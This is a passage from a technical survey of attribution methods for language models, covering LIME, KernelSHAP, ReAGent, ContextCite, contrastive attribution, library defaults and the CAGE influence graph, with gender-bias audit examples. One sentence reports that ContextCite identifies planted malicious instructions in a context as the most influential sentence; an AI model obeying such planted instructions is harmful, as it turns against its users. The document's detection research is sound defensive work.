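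$$\arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ makes versions $z$ that are close to the original text $x$ count more, where $D$ is the distance between the two texts and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. The penalty $\Omega$ limits how many words may have a nonzero weight, and these word weights are the scores.

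In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy, but LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

The width of the neighbourhood alone can decide whether "good" in "not good" counts as positive, neutral or negative. If an analyst fits a linear model without a penalty to all four versions of the text and weights them equally, "not" scores −0.8 and "good" scores 0.2, the same as their Shapley values. If the weight halves with each missing word, the scores become −1.0 and 0. With a very narrow neighbourhood, they approach the leave-one-out scores, and "good" becomes negative. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that there may be no faithful linear model if the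 classifier is highly non-linear even near the text, though the size of the fitting error gives some indication of this.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, keeps LIME's regression but replaces the distance-based weight with one that yields Shapley values. For a subset of $k$ out of $M$ words, the weight is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, which forces the linear model to match the real output at both ends. With ten words, a subset of one or nine words has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. The exact regression would need every subset, but KernelSHAP can estimate the scores from a sample. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes an equivalent procedure that draws subsets in proportion to this weight. Every run helps to estimate the scores of all the words, so the method needs fewer runs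 than sampling separately for each word. A second sample will give slightly different scores.

### What it means to remove a word

An attribution method for tables of numbers can replace a missing age with the average age, but there is no average word. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a subset of features as the model's expected output given those features. In practice, the software usually treats features as independent, so it may fill the gap after "not" with a word that never follows "not".

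Deleting a word often leaves a broken sentence. Removing "film" from "The film was not good" leaves "The was not good". Such sentences are rare in the text language models train on, so the output may change because the sentence is broken rather than because "film" mattered. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) warn in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* that omitting words often disrupts grammar and makes the generated text unstable.

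Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the word's position. Masking suits BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words, but most models that generate text were not trained with mask tokens. An earlier method for explaining generated text fine-tuned the model to handle blanks. Zhao and Shan (2024) object in *ReAGent* that such an explanation may describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

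Substituting a plausible word keeps the text natural, but the score then depends on the replacement as well as the original. Replacing "good" with "bad" may change the output much more than replacing it with "great". This dependence is useful in the swap test for bias, where the auditor wants to compare two particular names. Most other words have no obvious alternative, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one.

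### Letting a language model choose the replacement

ReAGent replaces tokens with predictions from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. It starts with random scores, then repeatedly replaces a random 30 percent of the tokens and measures how far the probability of the target token falls. If the probability falls, the replaced tokens' scores rise and the others' scores drop. The loop ends when the target is still among the model's top three candidates after RoBERTa replaces the 70 percent of tokens with the lowest scores.

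Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and on three tasks: completing a sentence with a related word, answering "why" questions about short stories, and continuing biographies. They averaged the results over tasks and over models, which gave 18 comparisons with seven other methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients. ReAGent came first in 17 of them. Its advantage was less consistent on individual tasks, and LIME did far better than ReAGent on biographies with the smallest GPT-2 they tested.

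One test measured how often the top-scoring tokens included the word that should determine the answer, such as "Tennessee" when the model predicts "Nashville". ReAGent's top tokens included it in 93 percent of cases, compared with 99 percent for Integrated Gradients. But ReAGent's top tokens more often excluded an irrelevant sentence in the middle of the prompt (71 percent against 50 percent).

Plausible replacements did not make ReAGent's scores more faithful overall in Zhao and Shan's tests. When they replaced RoBERTa's words with random ones, the random words did better on all six models by one measure of faithfulness and on four by the other. RoBERTa's clear benefit was speed, with an average of 108 to 364 steps per model instead of more than 3,000. Even that is slow compared with leave-one-out, which needs one extra run per token, or about 35 to 50 runs for the average prompt in these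 tests.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing any single replacement. Their score compares the probability of the response $r$ given the prompt $p$ with its average probability over every token $v$ that could stand in position $i$:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(r \mid p_{i\to v})\,P(v \mid p_{\setminus i})}$$

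The last factor is the probability of $v$ given the rest of the prompt, before and after the gap. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the method uses Bayes' rule to calculate this probability from the probabilities of the tokens after the gap. Weighting by this factor gives unlikely words almost no influence on the average.

A negative score means that other words would have made the response more likely. In one prompt, a small Llama model gave a garbled response, and the second half of "Passage" had a negative score. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" produced a coherent answer.

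A score near zero is harder to interpret, because the rest of the prompt may limit the plausible replacements to similar tokens. If a prompt mentions "Emily" and later says "her", most plausible replacements are other women's names. The score for "Emily" would then reflect little of the effect of gender, even if gender changed the whole letter.

Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, but on only seven prompts. On six of the models they compared it with occlusion, LIME, ReAGent and two gradient methods, and in most cases it did better or nearly as well. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so scoring a 40-token prompt requires running the model on two million versions of it. To reduce this computation, they suggest using only the most probable replacements in future, which would bring the method closer to ordinary substitution.

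### Long prompts and whole sentences

Leave-one-out on a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 extra runs. If the response stays fixed, each run gives the probability of every token in it, so the same runs can explain the entire response. If the model has to write a new response each time, leave-one-out takes much more compute.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the number of runs by scoring whole sentences of the context, such as an article the model has to summarise. Each run keeps a random half of the sentences on average and measures the probability $p$ of the original response. A linear model then predicts that probability from the sentences that are present:

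$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight $w_i$ is its score. The left side can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of them to zero. Because a response usually depends on only a handful of sentences, the method can use fewer runs than there are sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the response.

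Removing many sentences at once also helps when the text repeats a fact. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting only one may change nothing, so leave-one-out scores both zero. Removing a random half of the sentences will sometimes remove both, and the drop in probability then shows that the fact mattered.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets for question answering and summarising. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and a measure of textual similarity. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi. ContextCite also ranked planted malicious instructions as the most influential sentence more than 95 percent of the time. Such instructions are unusually easy to find because a successful attack overrides everything else in the context.

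*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation of leave-one-out, but this is true only if the sentences don't interact. In the "not good" example, a linear fit to random subsets gives "good" a positive score, while leave-one-out gives it a negative one. *AttriBoT* speeds up leave-one-out, partly by running a smaller model in place of the one under study, and finds that smaller models give less faithful scores.

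Sentence scores may be too coarse for a bias audit. If "Emily worked as a nurse for six years" gets a high score, the reason could be the name, the occupation or the experience. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same regression to single tokens, again assuming that most have no effect.

Token scores for long prompts are often noisy. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid a password in irrelevant text and asked a model, mainly Llama 2 7B, to repeat the password. They tested several methods, including TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. All of them gave a substantial share of the total score to the irrelevant text, and with 10,000 tokens this share could exceed 90 percent.

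The measure is strict because small scores on irrelevant tokens add up. If 50 relevant tokens score 1 each and 3,950 irrelevant ones score 0.02 each, the irrelevant text gets 61 percent of the total even though the ranking is perfect. The percentages may overstate the problem for an auditor who reads only the top few tokens, but an auditor who adds up scores over paragraphs could be badly misled.

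### Models that return only text

When a company's interface to its model exposes no gradients, activations or attention weights, an analyst can measure a word's effect on the output only by removing or replacing text. Some interfaces provide probabilities, and ReAGent was designed for these. ContextCite needs the interface to provide probabilities for a response that the analyst supplies, not just for newly generated tokens. If the interface returns only text, the analyst has to compare whole responses.

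ConceptX, by Amara and colleagues, scores only words with substantial meaning, such as nouns and verbs. It removes different sets of these words from the prompt, or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms, and has the model answer again. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, which ConceptX compares with a target. The target can be the original answer, a reference text or a single word such as "woman". A word's score is the difference between the answers' average similarity to the target when the word is in the prompt and when it isn't.

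One test compared ConceptX with TokenSHAP on 240 instructions that ended with "You are a woman." or "You are a man." and tended to produce stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of cases on each of three models, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10 percent. Part of this gap arises because ConceptX ranks fewer words, so any one of them is more likely to reach the top two by chance. The test also counts a high rank as correct without checking whether the answer was biased.

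Leaving out function words can also miss negation. In "not good", ConceptX may score "good" and ignore "not". On Gemma 3 4B, Amara and colleagues found that removing TokenSHAP's top word changed the predicted sentiment of film reviews more than removing ConceptX's. They attribute the difference to words like "not" and "without". On Mistral 7B, ConceptX did slightly better.

Comparing texts requires more computation because a model's outputs vary randomly. Suppose half of a model's reference letters mention competence. With 100 letters for each of two prompts, the difference between them has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an effect of 5 points would be too small to distinguish from random variation. Testing every word of a 100-word prompt this way would take about 10,000 letters.

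*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that queries the model only during training. A small network is trained on the model's prompts and responses to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. It is then used to train a second network, which picks out the prompt sentences that best match a given sentence of the response. Training takes 20,000 queries, and explaining a new prompt takes none. The paper's sentence-level version of LIME needs about 1,000 queries for each prompt, so the trained method uses fewer queries overall after about 20 prompts.

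To measure faithfulness, they had the model write short biographies from lists of facts, first with only the selected facts and then with only the others. The gap is how much better the first text supported the original sentence than the second did. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.108 for their method, 0.131 for LIME and −0.244 for random selection. When they instead measured how similar the sentences were in meaning, LIME scored 0.301, simple string matching between the facts and the biography scored 0.240, and their method scored only 0.023.

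Their method also removes nothing from the prompt it explains. It has learned which prompt sentences usually go with which responses, and Rezaee and colleagues call this observational rather than causal. If a model often writes warmer letters for women, the trained network could attribute a letter's warmth to the sentence with the woman's name even if the letter would have been just as warm for a man.

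## Choosing what to explain in a generated text

When a user asks for a French translation of "The dog is black.", a language model writes "Le chien est noir." Someone who asks why it wrote "noir" might want to know which earlier tokens made that word likely, which word of the prompt it translates, or what in the prompt led to the whole sentence. The same attribution method can give a different heat map for each question, and the map doesn't show which question it was made for.

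### The attribution contract

Nguyen calls the full statement of such a question an attribution contract. It has five elements:

- the score, which is the number to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability;
- the conditioning, or what the analyst holds fixed;
- the target output, such as one token or a whole sentence;
- the generation process, which for most language models means writing one token after another;
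- the eligible features, which are the parts of the text that may receive credit.

A fixed token keeps its real value while other tokens change. In Integrated Gradients, its embedding is the same at every point on the path, so its score is exactly zero.

For "noir", an analyst can choose between three settings:

| Setting | Score | Held fixed | Tokens that may receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
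| Prompt-only | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
| Whole-span | log-probability of "Le chien est noir" | the French sentence | the prompt |

In Nguyen's example, Integrated Gradients assigns most of the attribution to "Le chien est" in the next-token setting and to "black" in the prompt-only setting.

In the whole-span setting, the quantity being explained is the sum of the log-probabilities of the generated tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A prompt token's whole-span score is therefore the sum of its prompt-only scores for those tokens. Suppose that changing "French" to "Spanish" in the prompt lowers the log-probabilities of "Le", "chien", "est" and "noir" by 4, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, while changing "black" to "white" affects only "noir" and lowers it by 6. In the prompt-only setting for "noir", "black" scores 6 and "French" scores 0.5, but in the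 whole-span setting "French" scores 8 and "black" still scores 6. The instruction to write French matters little for "noir" because the fixed words "Le chien est" already make a French word likely.

None of these scores measures a property of the whole text, such as how warm a letter is. To measure such a property, the analyst needs a function that turns text into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls this function a scalarizer.

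### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a detail that the document does not contain. An analyst computes attribution scores for the invented token and finds that most of the attribution goes to the preceding words of the summary and little to the document. These scores do not show that the document had nothing to do with the error. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating attribution to the model's own text as an answer to a question about the prompt.

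The scores may be correct, since the preceding words did help to predict the token. To find out which part of the document contributed to the error, the analyst has to hold the summary generated so far fixed and assign scores only to the document. This choice affects what the analyst tries to repair, because a next-token map draws attention to how the model continues its own text, while a prompt-only map draws it to a passage in the document.

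Even with the summary held fixed, a map for the wrong word may not show where the error began. Suppose the document describes a French company with its head office in Lyon, and the summary places the company "in the French capital, Paris". Once the summary contains "the French capital", "Paris" is almost certain whatever the document says, so even a prompt-only map for "Paris" will show little effect. The error began at "capital", so that is the token to explain. Walker and Ewetz designed their method, CAGE, to trace such influence back through the generated text.

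### How much the choices change the scores

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices using OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, and 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, and Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, with zero vectors as the baseline, to explain the logit of each generated token.

In the next-token setting, the generated prefix received 29 percent of the attribution (counting positive and negative scores alike), the question 25 percent, and the system prompt, with its general instructions, 10 percent. The other 36 percent went to tokens that mark the structure of the chat, especially the marker at the start of the text, which often receives a lot of attention in models although it has no content. Some analysts leave such tokens out, as Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. Without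 them, the prefix would have 45 percent and the question 39 percent. The prefix probably receives a larger share in longer answers, as it did in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*.

When Nguyen held the prefix fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed too. Its rank correlation with the next-token ranking was 0.63, and the two rankings shared only about half of their top five tokens.

This reordering depends on the method. The plain gradient and leave-one-out measure a prompt token's effect with every other token in place, so fixing the prefix would remove it from the map but leave the ranking of the prompt tokens unchanged. Integrated Gradients moves all eligible tokens away from the baseline together, so in the next-token setting it measures the prompt's effect partly at points where the prefix is also only partway from the baseline. Fixing the prefix can also change the ranking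 under Shapley values, because they average over texts with parts of the prefix missing.

The choice of score mattered about as much. For the same generated token, Nguyen compared rankings of the prompt tokens based on its logit, its log-probability and its probability:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
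| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The gradient of a token's log-probability shows why the logit gives different results:

$$\nabla \log p_a = \nabla \ell_a - \sum_v p_v \nabla \ell_v$$

Here $\ell_a$ is the logit of the generated token $a$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A prompt token that raises all logits equally receives attribution for the logit of "noir" but none for the log-probability of "noir", because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

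The disagreement between probability and log-probability is more surprising, since each rises whenever the other does. At any single input, their gradients differ only by the factor $p_a$, which cannot change a ranking. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points, and using probability as the score gives more weight to points where the token is likely.

These experiments cover one attribution method and very short answers. They are good evidence that an analyst has to report the setting, but they don't show how much the choice would matter for a 200-token letter.

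### Expert routing and diffusion

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A tiny change in a token's vector can make the router pick a different expert, and the output may then change abruptly.

Integrated Gradients misses the jumps in output that occur when a model switches experts. Suppose one expert returns *x* and handles inputs below 1, while another returns *x* + 3 and handles the rest. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 5. Integrated Gradients gives a score of only 2, because the slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump. Adding more points to the path does not recover the missing 3. If the analyst freezes the choice of expert made at the real input, the function is *x* + 3 along the whole path. The output then rises from 3 to 5, and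 the score of 2 accounts for the full change. But freezing has raised the baseline output from 0 to 3, so the score still leaves out the effect of switching experts.

Nguyen tested this on 60 of the questions, measuring the completeness error as a percentage of the output difference that the scores should add up to. When the router's choices were recomputed at every point, the median error was 56 percent with 20 points, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200. With frozen choices, the median error fell from 37 percent with 50 points to 17 percent with 200. Freezing reduced the error on all 60 questions with 50 points and on 57 of them with 200. Small trials on two other mixture-of-experts models gave similar results.

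The rank correlations in the previous section come from the same model, so integration errors may account for some of the disagreement. Repeating the comparison on a model without experts would show how much.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced experts in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 and used first and second derivatives to predict how the logit difference between two answers would change. Increasing the number of points from 5 to 20 barely reduced the prediction error. Preventing later layers from switching experts reduced it by about 99 percent on both models, while the effects of the replacements kept more than 90 percent of their average size. Most of the error therefore came from these switches, even though they contributed little to the average effect. A correction that lets later experts switch reduces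 the error by 60 percent on Qwen3.6 and 47 percent on Gemma 4, but it currently takes more computation than running the edited model. For an analyst with only a few edits to test, running them is the better option.

A masked-diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over many steps, in no fixed order, so there is no single next token to explain. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst can explain one of the partly filled texts, look for the step that settled on "Paris", or attribute the final answer to the words of the prompt.

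Steerling-8B is a masked-diffusion model from Guide Labs, Nguyen's employer. For this model, the analysis replays the order in which it filled in the blanks, so that order stays fixed along the path. The completeness error generally fell as the number of points grew. On the base model, it was 26 percent with 128 points and 18 percent with 256. On a version trained to follow instructions, it was 13 percent with 2,048 points. OLMoE and Steerling differ in size, architecture and training data, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence about the cause than the frozen-router experiment does.

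A ranking can still be useful when its completeness error is large. Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores (deletion), and in another test restored them in that order (insertion). OLMoE's rankings did better than random ones for 91 percent of the generated tokens under deletion and 78 percent under insertion. This advantage was only weakly correlated with the size of the completeness error (−0.26 and −0.22). As with noisy scores on long prompts, the error matters most to an auditor who adds up scores over whole paragraphs, because the missing amount could belong to any paragraph.

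Nguyen adds that such tests have to match the setting. An analyst checking a prompt-only map should change only the prompt and score the original answer again. If the model writes a new answer instead, the test no longer measures how the prompt affected the original one.

### Why this token and not another

Contrastive attribution explains why a model preferred one token to a particular alternative. Yin and Neubig do this by replacing the score of a single token with the difference between two. For gradient times input, the score of input token $i$ becomes

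$$S_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}(\ell_a - \ell_b)$$

where $a$ is the token the model chose and $b$ is the alternative. Evidence that supports both options equally cancels out. In "Can you stop the dog from barking", for example, this applies to the evidence that the verb ends in "-ing".

This makes the method useful for choices linked to a social group. Suppose a model is given "The nurse was late because" and assigns "she" a logit of 5 and "he" a logit of 3, which makes "she" 7.4 times as likely. Deleting "because" lowers both logits by 3. Replacing "nurse" with "person" lowers the logit for "she" by 1 and raises the logit for "he" by 0.6. An ordinary map for "she" therefore scores "because" at 3 and "nurse" at 1, while the contrastive map scores them at 0 and 1.6. With "person" in the sentence, "she" is only 1.5 times as likely as "he", so the occupation accounts for most of the model's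 preference for "she".

The gradient of the log-probability of token $a$ already compares $a$ with the alternatives. It is the average of $\nabla(\ell_a - \ell_v)$ over all tokens $v$, weighted by their probabilities. If "she" and "he" are the only likely words, this gradient ranks the input tokens in the same order as the contrast between those two words. If "they", "the" and "her" are also likely, it mixes several comparisons.

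Yin and Neubig tested contrastive maps on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo with sentences in which a known word determines the correct form of another. Overall, the contrastive maps identified that word better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4 percent of the time without a map, 64.0 percent with ordinary gradient times input and 65.6 percent with the contrastive version. For maps made by erasing words, the contrastive version raised accuracy only from 63.1 to 64.6 percent, but it raised the share of maps that students called useful from 47 to 65 percent.

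Contrasts can also show which distinctions depend on the same evidence. Yin and Neubig compared the predicted word "he" with 10,000 alternatives from the vocabulary and grouped the alternatives that produced similar maps. One group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female pronouns. GPT-2 often relied on names such as "Veronica" and on other gendered words to predict the right gender. When it predicted the wrong one, the maps often highlighted a gender-neutral name or words for someone of the other gender.

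An analyst comparing two candidate words should subtract their logits first and then compute the attribution scores. Sarti and colleagues compared "she" and "he" as translations of the Turkish pronoun for 49 occupations. The difference in probability had a correlation of 0.44 (ignoring the sign) with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. The difference in gradient scores for the occupation word had a correlation of 0.00, although only the occupation varied between sentences. This is probably because they compared two finished maps, in which each score was the length of a gradient. If the gradient is (3, 0) for "he" and (0, 3) for "she", both lengths are 3 and their difference is 0, but the gradient of the logit difference is (3, −3), which has a length of 4.2.

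Contrastive attribution also requires a suitable alternative, which many texts lack. Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, computer tasks, mathematics and programming. In each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on course. They also required the model to have clearly preferred the wrong token. Only about a fifth of the failures qualified, ranging from 17 percent on computer tasks to 41 percent in mathematics.

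In one case that qualified, the user had forbidden commas, but the smallest model wrote one instead of "and". The word "commas" in the prompt did not count against the comma in that model, but it clearly did in a larger one. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained, even when Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the layers. All these tasks have answers that a grader can mark wrong, whereas a reference letter that is slightly cooler throughout may have no single token where it goes wrong.

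### What Inseq and Captum assume

Software libraries make many of these choices for their users. For decoder-only models, Inseq scores all the preceding text, including the generated prefix, as in the next-token setting. For translation models with a separate encoder, it scores only the source sentence unless the user asks for the prefix as well.

For gradient methods, Inseq by default displays the length of each token's gradient and scales the scores for each generated token so that they add up to one. The map therefore shows neither the direction nor the absolute size of an effect. In the example of the French company, if only the document's tokens were scored, their scores for "Paris" would add up to one even if the document had almost no effect on that word.

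Inseq explains the probability by default. Nguyen's correlation of 0.62 and the formula for the gradient both contradict the claim in Inseq's tutorial, *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*, that moving from logits to probabilities does not affect the scores. Inseq also offers contrastive scores, but with a warning about words that split into tokens differently. If "helpless" becomes "hel" and "pless" while "helpful" becomes "hel", "pf" and "ul", there is no simple pair of tokens to compare.

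Captum, a library from Meta, computes scores for the input prompt and by default explains log-probabilities, according to its *LLM Attribution Classes*. Nguyen groups it with Inseq under the next-token setting, but Captum's code adds the same output tokens in every run and returns no scores for them. Its maps for single tokens are therefore prompt-only, and its map for the complete output is whole-span.

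*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used Captum's whole-span scores to check whether a model's answer and its later explanation of that answer depend on the same words in the question. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, the average rank correlation between the scores for the answer and those for the explanation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. Analysts who use the same setting can therefore still reach different conclusions if they use different attribution methods.

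The setting also affects how an auditor should read a result about gender. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) give a model the text "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and explain the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The name "Dave" scores 0.47 for golf and −0.45 for cooking, and "His" also scores positive for golf and negative for cooking. They describe these associations as potentially biased. But Captum holds the earlier words of the continuation fixed, so the score for cooking measures the effect of "Dave" when the list already contains golf and hiking. To find out whether the model mentions cooking less often for Dave than for Sarah, an auditor would need to swap the names and have the model write new lists.

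## Following influence through text the model has already written

A prompt can affect a later word of a response through an earlier one. Suppose a prompt describes Emily, who has a chemistry degree, and asks for a career recommendation. The model writes "She" and, a few words later, "teaching". The name may have had little direct effect on "teaching" but a large effect on "She", which then made "teaching" more likely.

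A common way to explain a longer output is to compute a map for each of its tokens, discard the scores assigned to generated tokens and add up the rest. Walker and Ewetz call this row attribution, because each map is one row of a table. Explaining only "teaching" includes the name's direct effect but misses any effect that passed through "She". Explaining the whole response includes the name's effect on "She", but gives every generated token equal weight, whether or not it influenced the recommendation.

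The sum is still the right score for the whole-span setting, where the goal is to explain the probability of the complete response, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at a particular word.

### The token influence graph

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), adds the indirect influence. It works with any attribution method that can score all the tokens before a prediction, and has four steps:

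1. Score every earlier token, in the prompt and the response, for its effect on each generated token. The scores form a table with one row per generated token.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that it adds up to one. Call the resulting matrix $A$, and give the prompt tokens rows of zeros.
4. Add up the influence along every path from one token to another:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

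Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $A$ contains the direct influences, $A^2$ contains those that pass through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum is finite because a token can influence only later tokens. To explain several output tokens together, the analyst adds their rows of $Y$.

The tokens and the scores in $A$ form a token influence graph. Walker and Ewetz call it an attribution graph, a name other researchers use for graphs of features inside a network.

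In the example, let the two prompt tokens be "Emily" (*p*₁) and "chemistry" (*p*₂), and the two generated tokens "She" (*g*₁) and "teaching" (*g*₂). Suppose the normalised scores are:

| Generated token | Emily | chemistry | She |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| teaching | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The direct score for "teaching" is twice as high from "chemistry" as from "Emily". The total for "Emily" is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73, and the total for "chemistry" is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. An auditor who saw only the direct scores might conclude that the recommendation rested mainly on the degree, but the totals suggest that it rested mainly on the name.

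### What the gains measure

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. To save computation, they scored sentences instead of tokens. They combined CAGE with five attribution methods: replacing sentences with end-of-sequence markers, context length probing, ReAGent, Integrated Gradients, and Integrated Gradients multiplied by attention weights. Context length probing makes the same replacements as the first method but measures the shift in the whole next-token distribution.

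They used three datasets. Math consists of short arithmetic problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted as distractors. MoreHopQA has questions that require several steps of reasoning. In Facts, the prompt lists nine claims from Wikipedia and tells the model to repeat three. The researchers picked those three claims at random and supplied them as the response. The Facts scores therefore measure how earlier claims affect the probability of later ones, not how a model would choose which claims to repeat.

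CAGE's headline gains, 40 percent on average and up to 134 percent, are for attribution coverage on Math alone. A relevant sentence counts as covered if its share of the total score is between half and one and a half times an even share. The largest gain was for ReAGent on the smaller Qwen model, where coverage rose from 0.196 to 0.458.

A map that gives every sentence the same score can get perfect coverage. With three relevant sentences and two distractors, a relevant sentence needs a share between 0.17 and 0.5, and a flat map gives it 0.2. Adding up many paths tends to even out the scores, so coverage could rise even if the map separates relevant sentences from distractors no better than before. The average increase also combines very different results, with coverage rising by about 87 percent for sentence replacement and ReAGent, 15 percent for context length probing, and 6 percent for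 the two methods based on Integrated Gradients.

The deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and plotted how quickly the probability of the original output fell. They report the area under the curve (RISE) and a version that adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the sizes of the drops (MAS), and lower is better for both. CAGE beat the summed maps in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 16 percent on Math and 11 percent on the other two datasets.

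### Where the assumptions can fail

Multiplying scores along a path assumes that "Emily" influenced the same property of "She" that then influenced "teaching", but the two scores may concern different properties. The name determines the pronoun's gender, while "teaching" may depend on the pronoun only because the sentence needs a subject, which "He" would also provide. "Emily" would still get a total of 0.73, although replacing it with "Greg" would change only the pronoun. An auditor can check this by changing "She" to "He" in the response and measuring the probability of "teaching" again.

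Normalising the rows hides how large the effects were, as it does in Inseq's default maps. If the raw scores for "She" were 0.009 and 0.001, its row would still be 0.9 and 0.1, and "Emily" would still get 0.73 even though the name had barely affected the pronoun.

Discrimination often works by making a good outcome less likely, and removing negative scores can erase this effect when an auditor is looking for it. Suppose the model recommends "engineering" even though "She" made it less likely, and the raw scores are 0.1 for "Emily", 0.2 for "chemistry" and −0.7 for "She". CAGE sets the last score to zero and rescales the others to 0.33 and 0.67, so the path through the pronoun disappears. With the signs kept, "Emily" would get 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.53, which would show that the name counted against the recommendation.

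Walker and Ewetz defend removing negative scores by arguing that they make totals flip sign and cancel out along the paths. They also cite an ablation study, but it supports normalisation more than the removal of negative scores. With sentence replacement on Qwen 3 8B and MoreHopQA, RISE (lower is better) was 0.241 for the summed maps. Adding up paths with raw scores reduced it to 0.214, removing negative scores reduced it to 0.212, and normalising the rows as well reduced it to 0.186. For attention-weighted Integrated Gradients, normalisation made RISE slightly worse (0.351 instead of 0.346), although they write that relaxing either constraint consistently hurts performance. The three versions they compared did not include dividing each row by the sum of its absolute values, which would keep the signs and still prevent the totals from growing out of control.

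The graph has no nodes for layers either. The score from "She" to "teaching" combines the effect of the word itself with the effect of everything the layers have added to its residual stream, including information copied from "Emily". If the attribution method also credits "Emily" directly for that information, CAGE can count it twice.

### Re-scoring a fixed text or writing a new one

As with Dave's hobbies, re-scoring a fixed response misses the name's effect on the response's earlier words. If an analyst replaces "Emily" with "Greg", the model still reads "She" in the fixed response, but it would probably write "He" in a new one.

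The difference can be large. Suppose the model recommends teaching with a probability of 0.6 after "She" and 0.2 after "He", whatever the name. It writes "She" with a probability of 0.95 for Emily and 0.05 for Greg, and "He" otherwise. Re-scoring the fixed text gives 0.6 for both names, so the name seems to have no effect. For newly written responses, the probability is an average over the pronouns $g$:

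$$P(\text{teaching} \mid \text{name}) = \sum_g P(g \mid \text{name})\,P(\text{teaching} \mid \text{name}, g)$$

This gives 0.58 for Emily and 0.22 for Greg. CAGE estimates the indirect effect from the original text, which contains "She" but not "He", so the graph doesn't show what would have followed "He".

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish three levels at which researchers can study a written chain of reasoning: the model's internal computations, the distribution of texts it could write, and a single text. They study single texts, partly to save computation and partly because a user who asks for an explanation has usually seen one particular answer.

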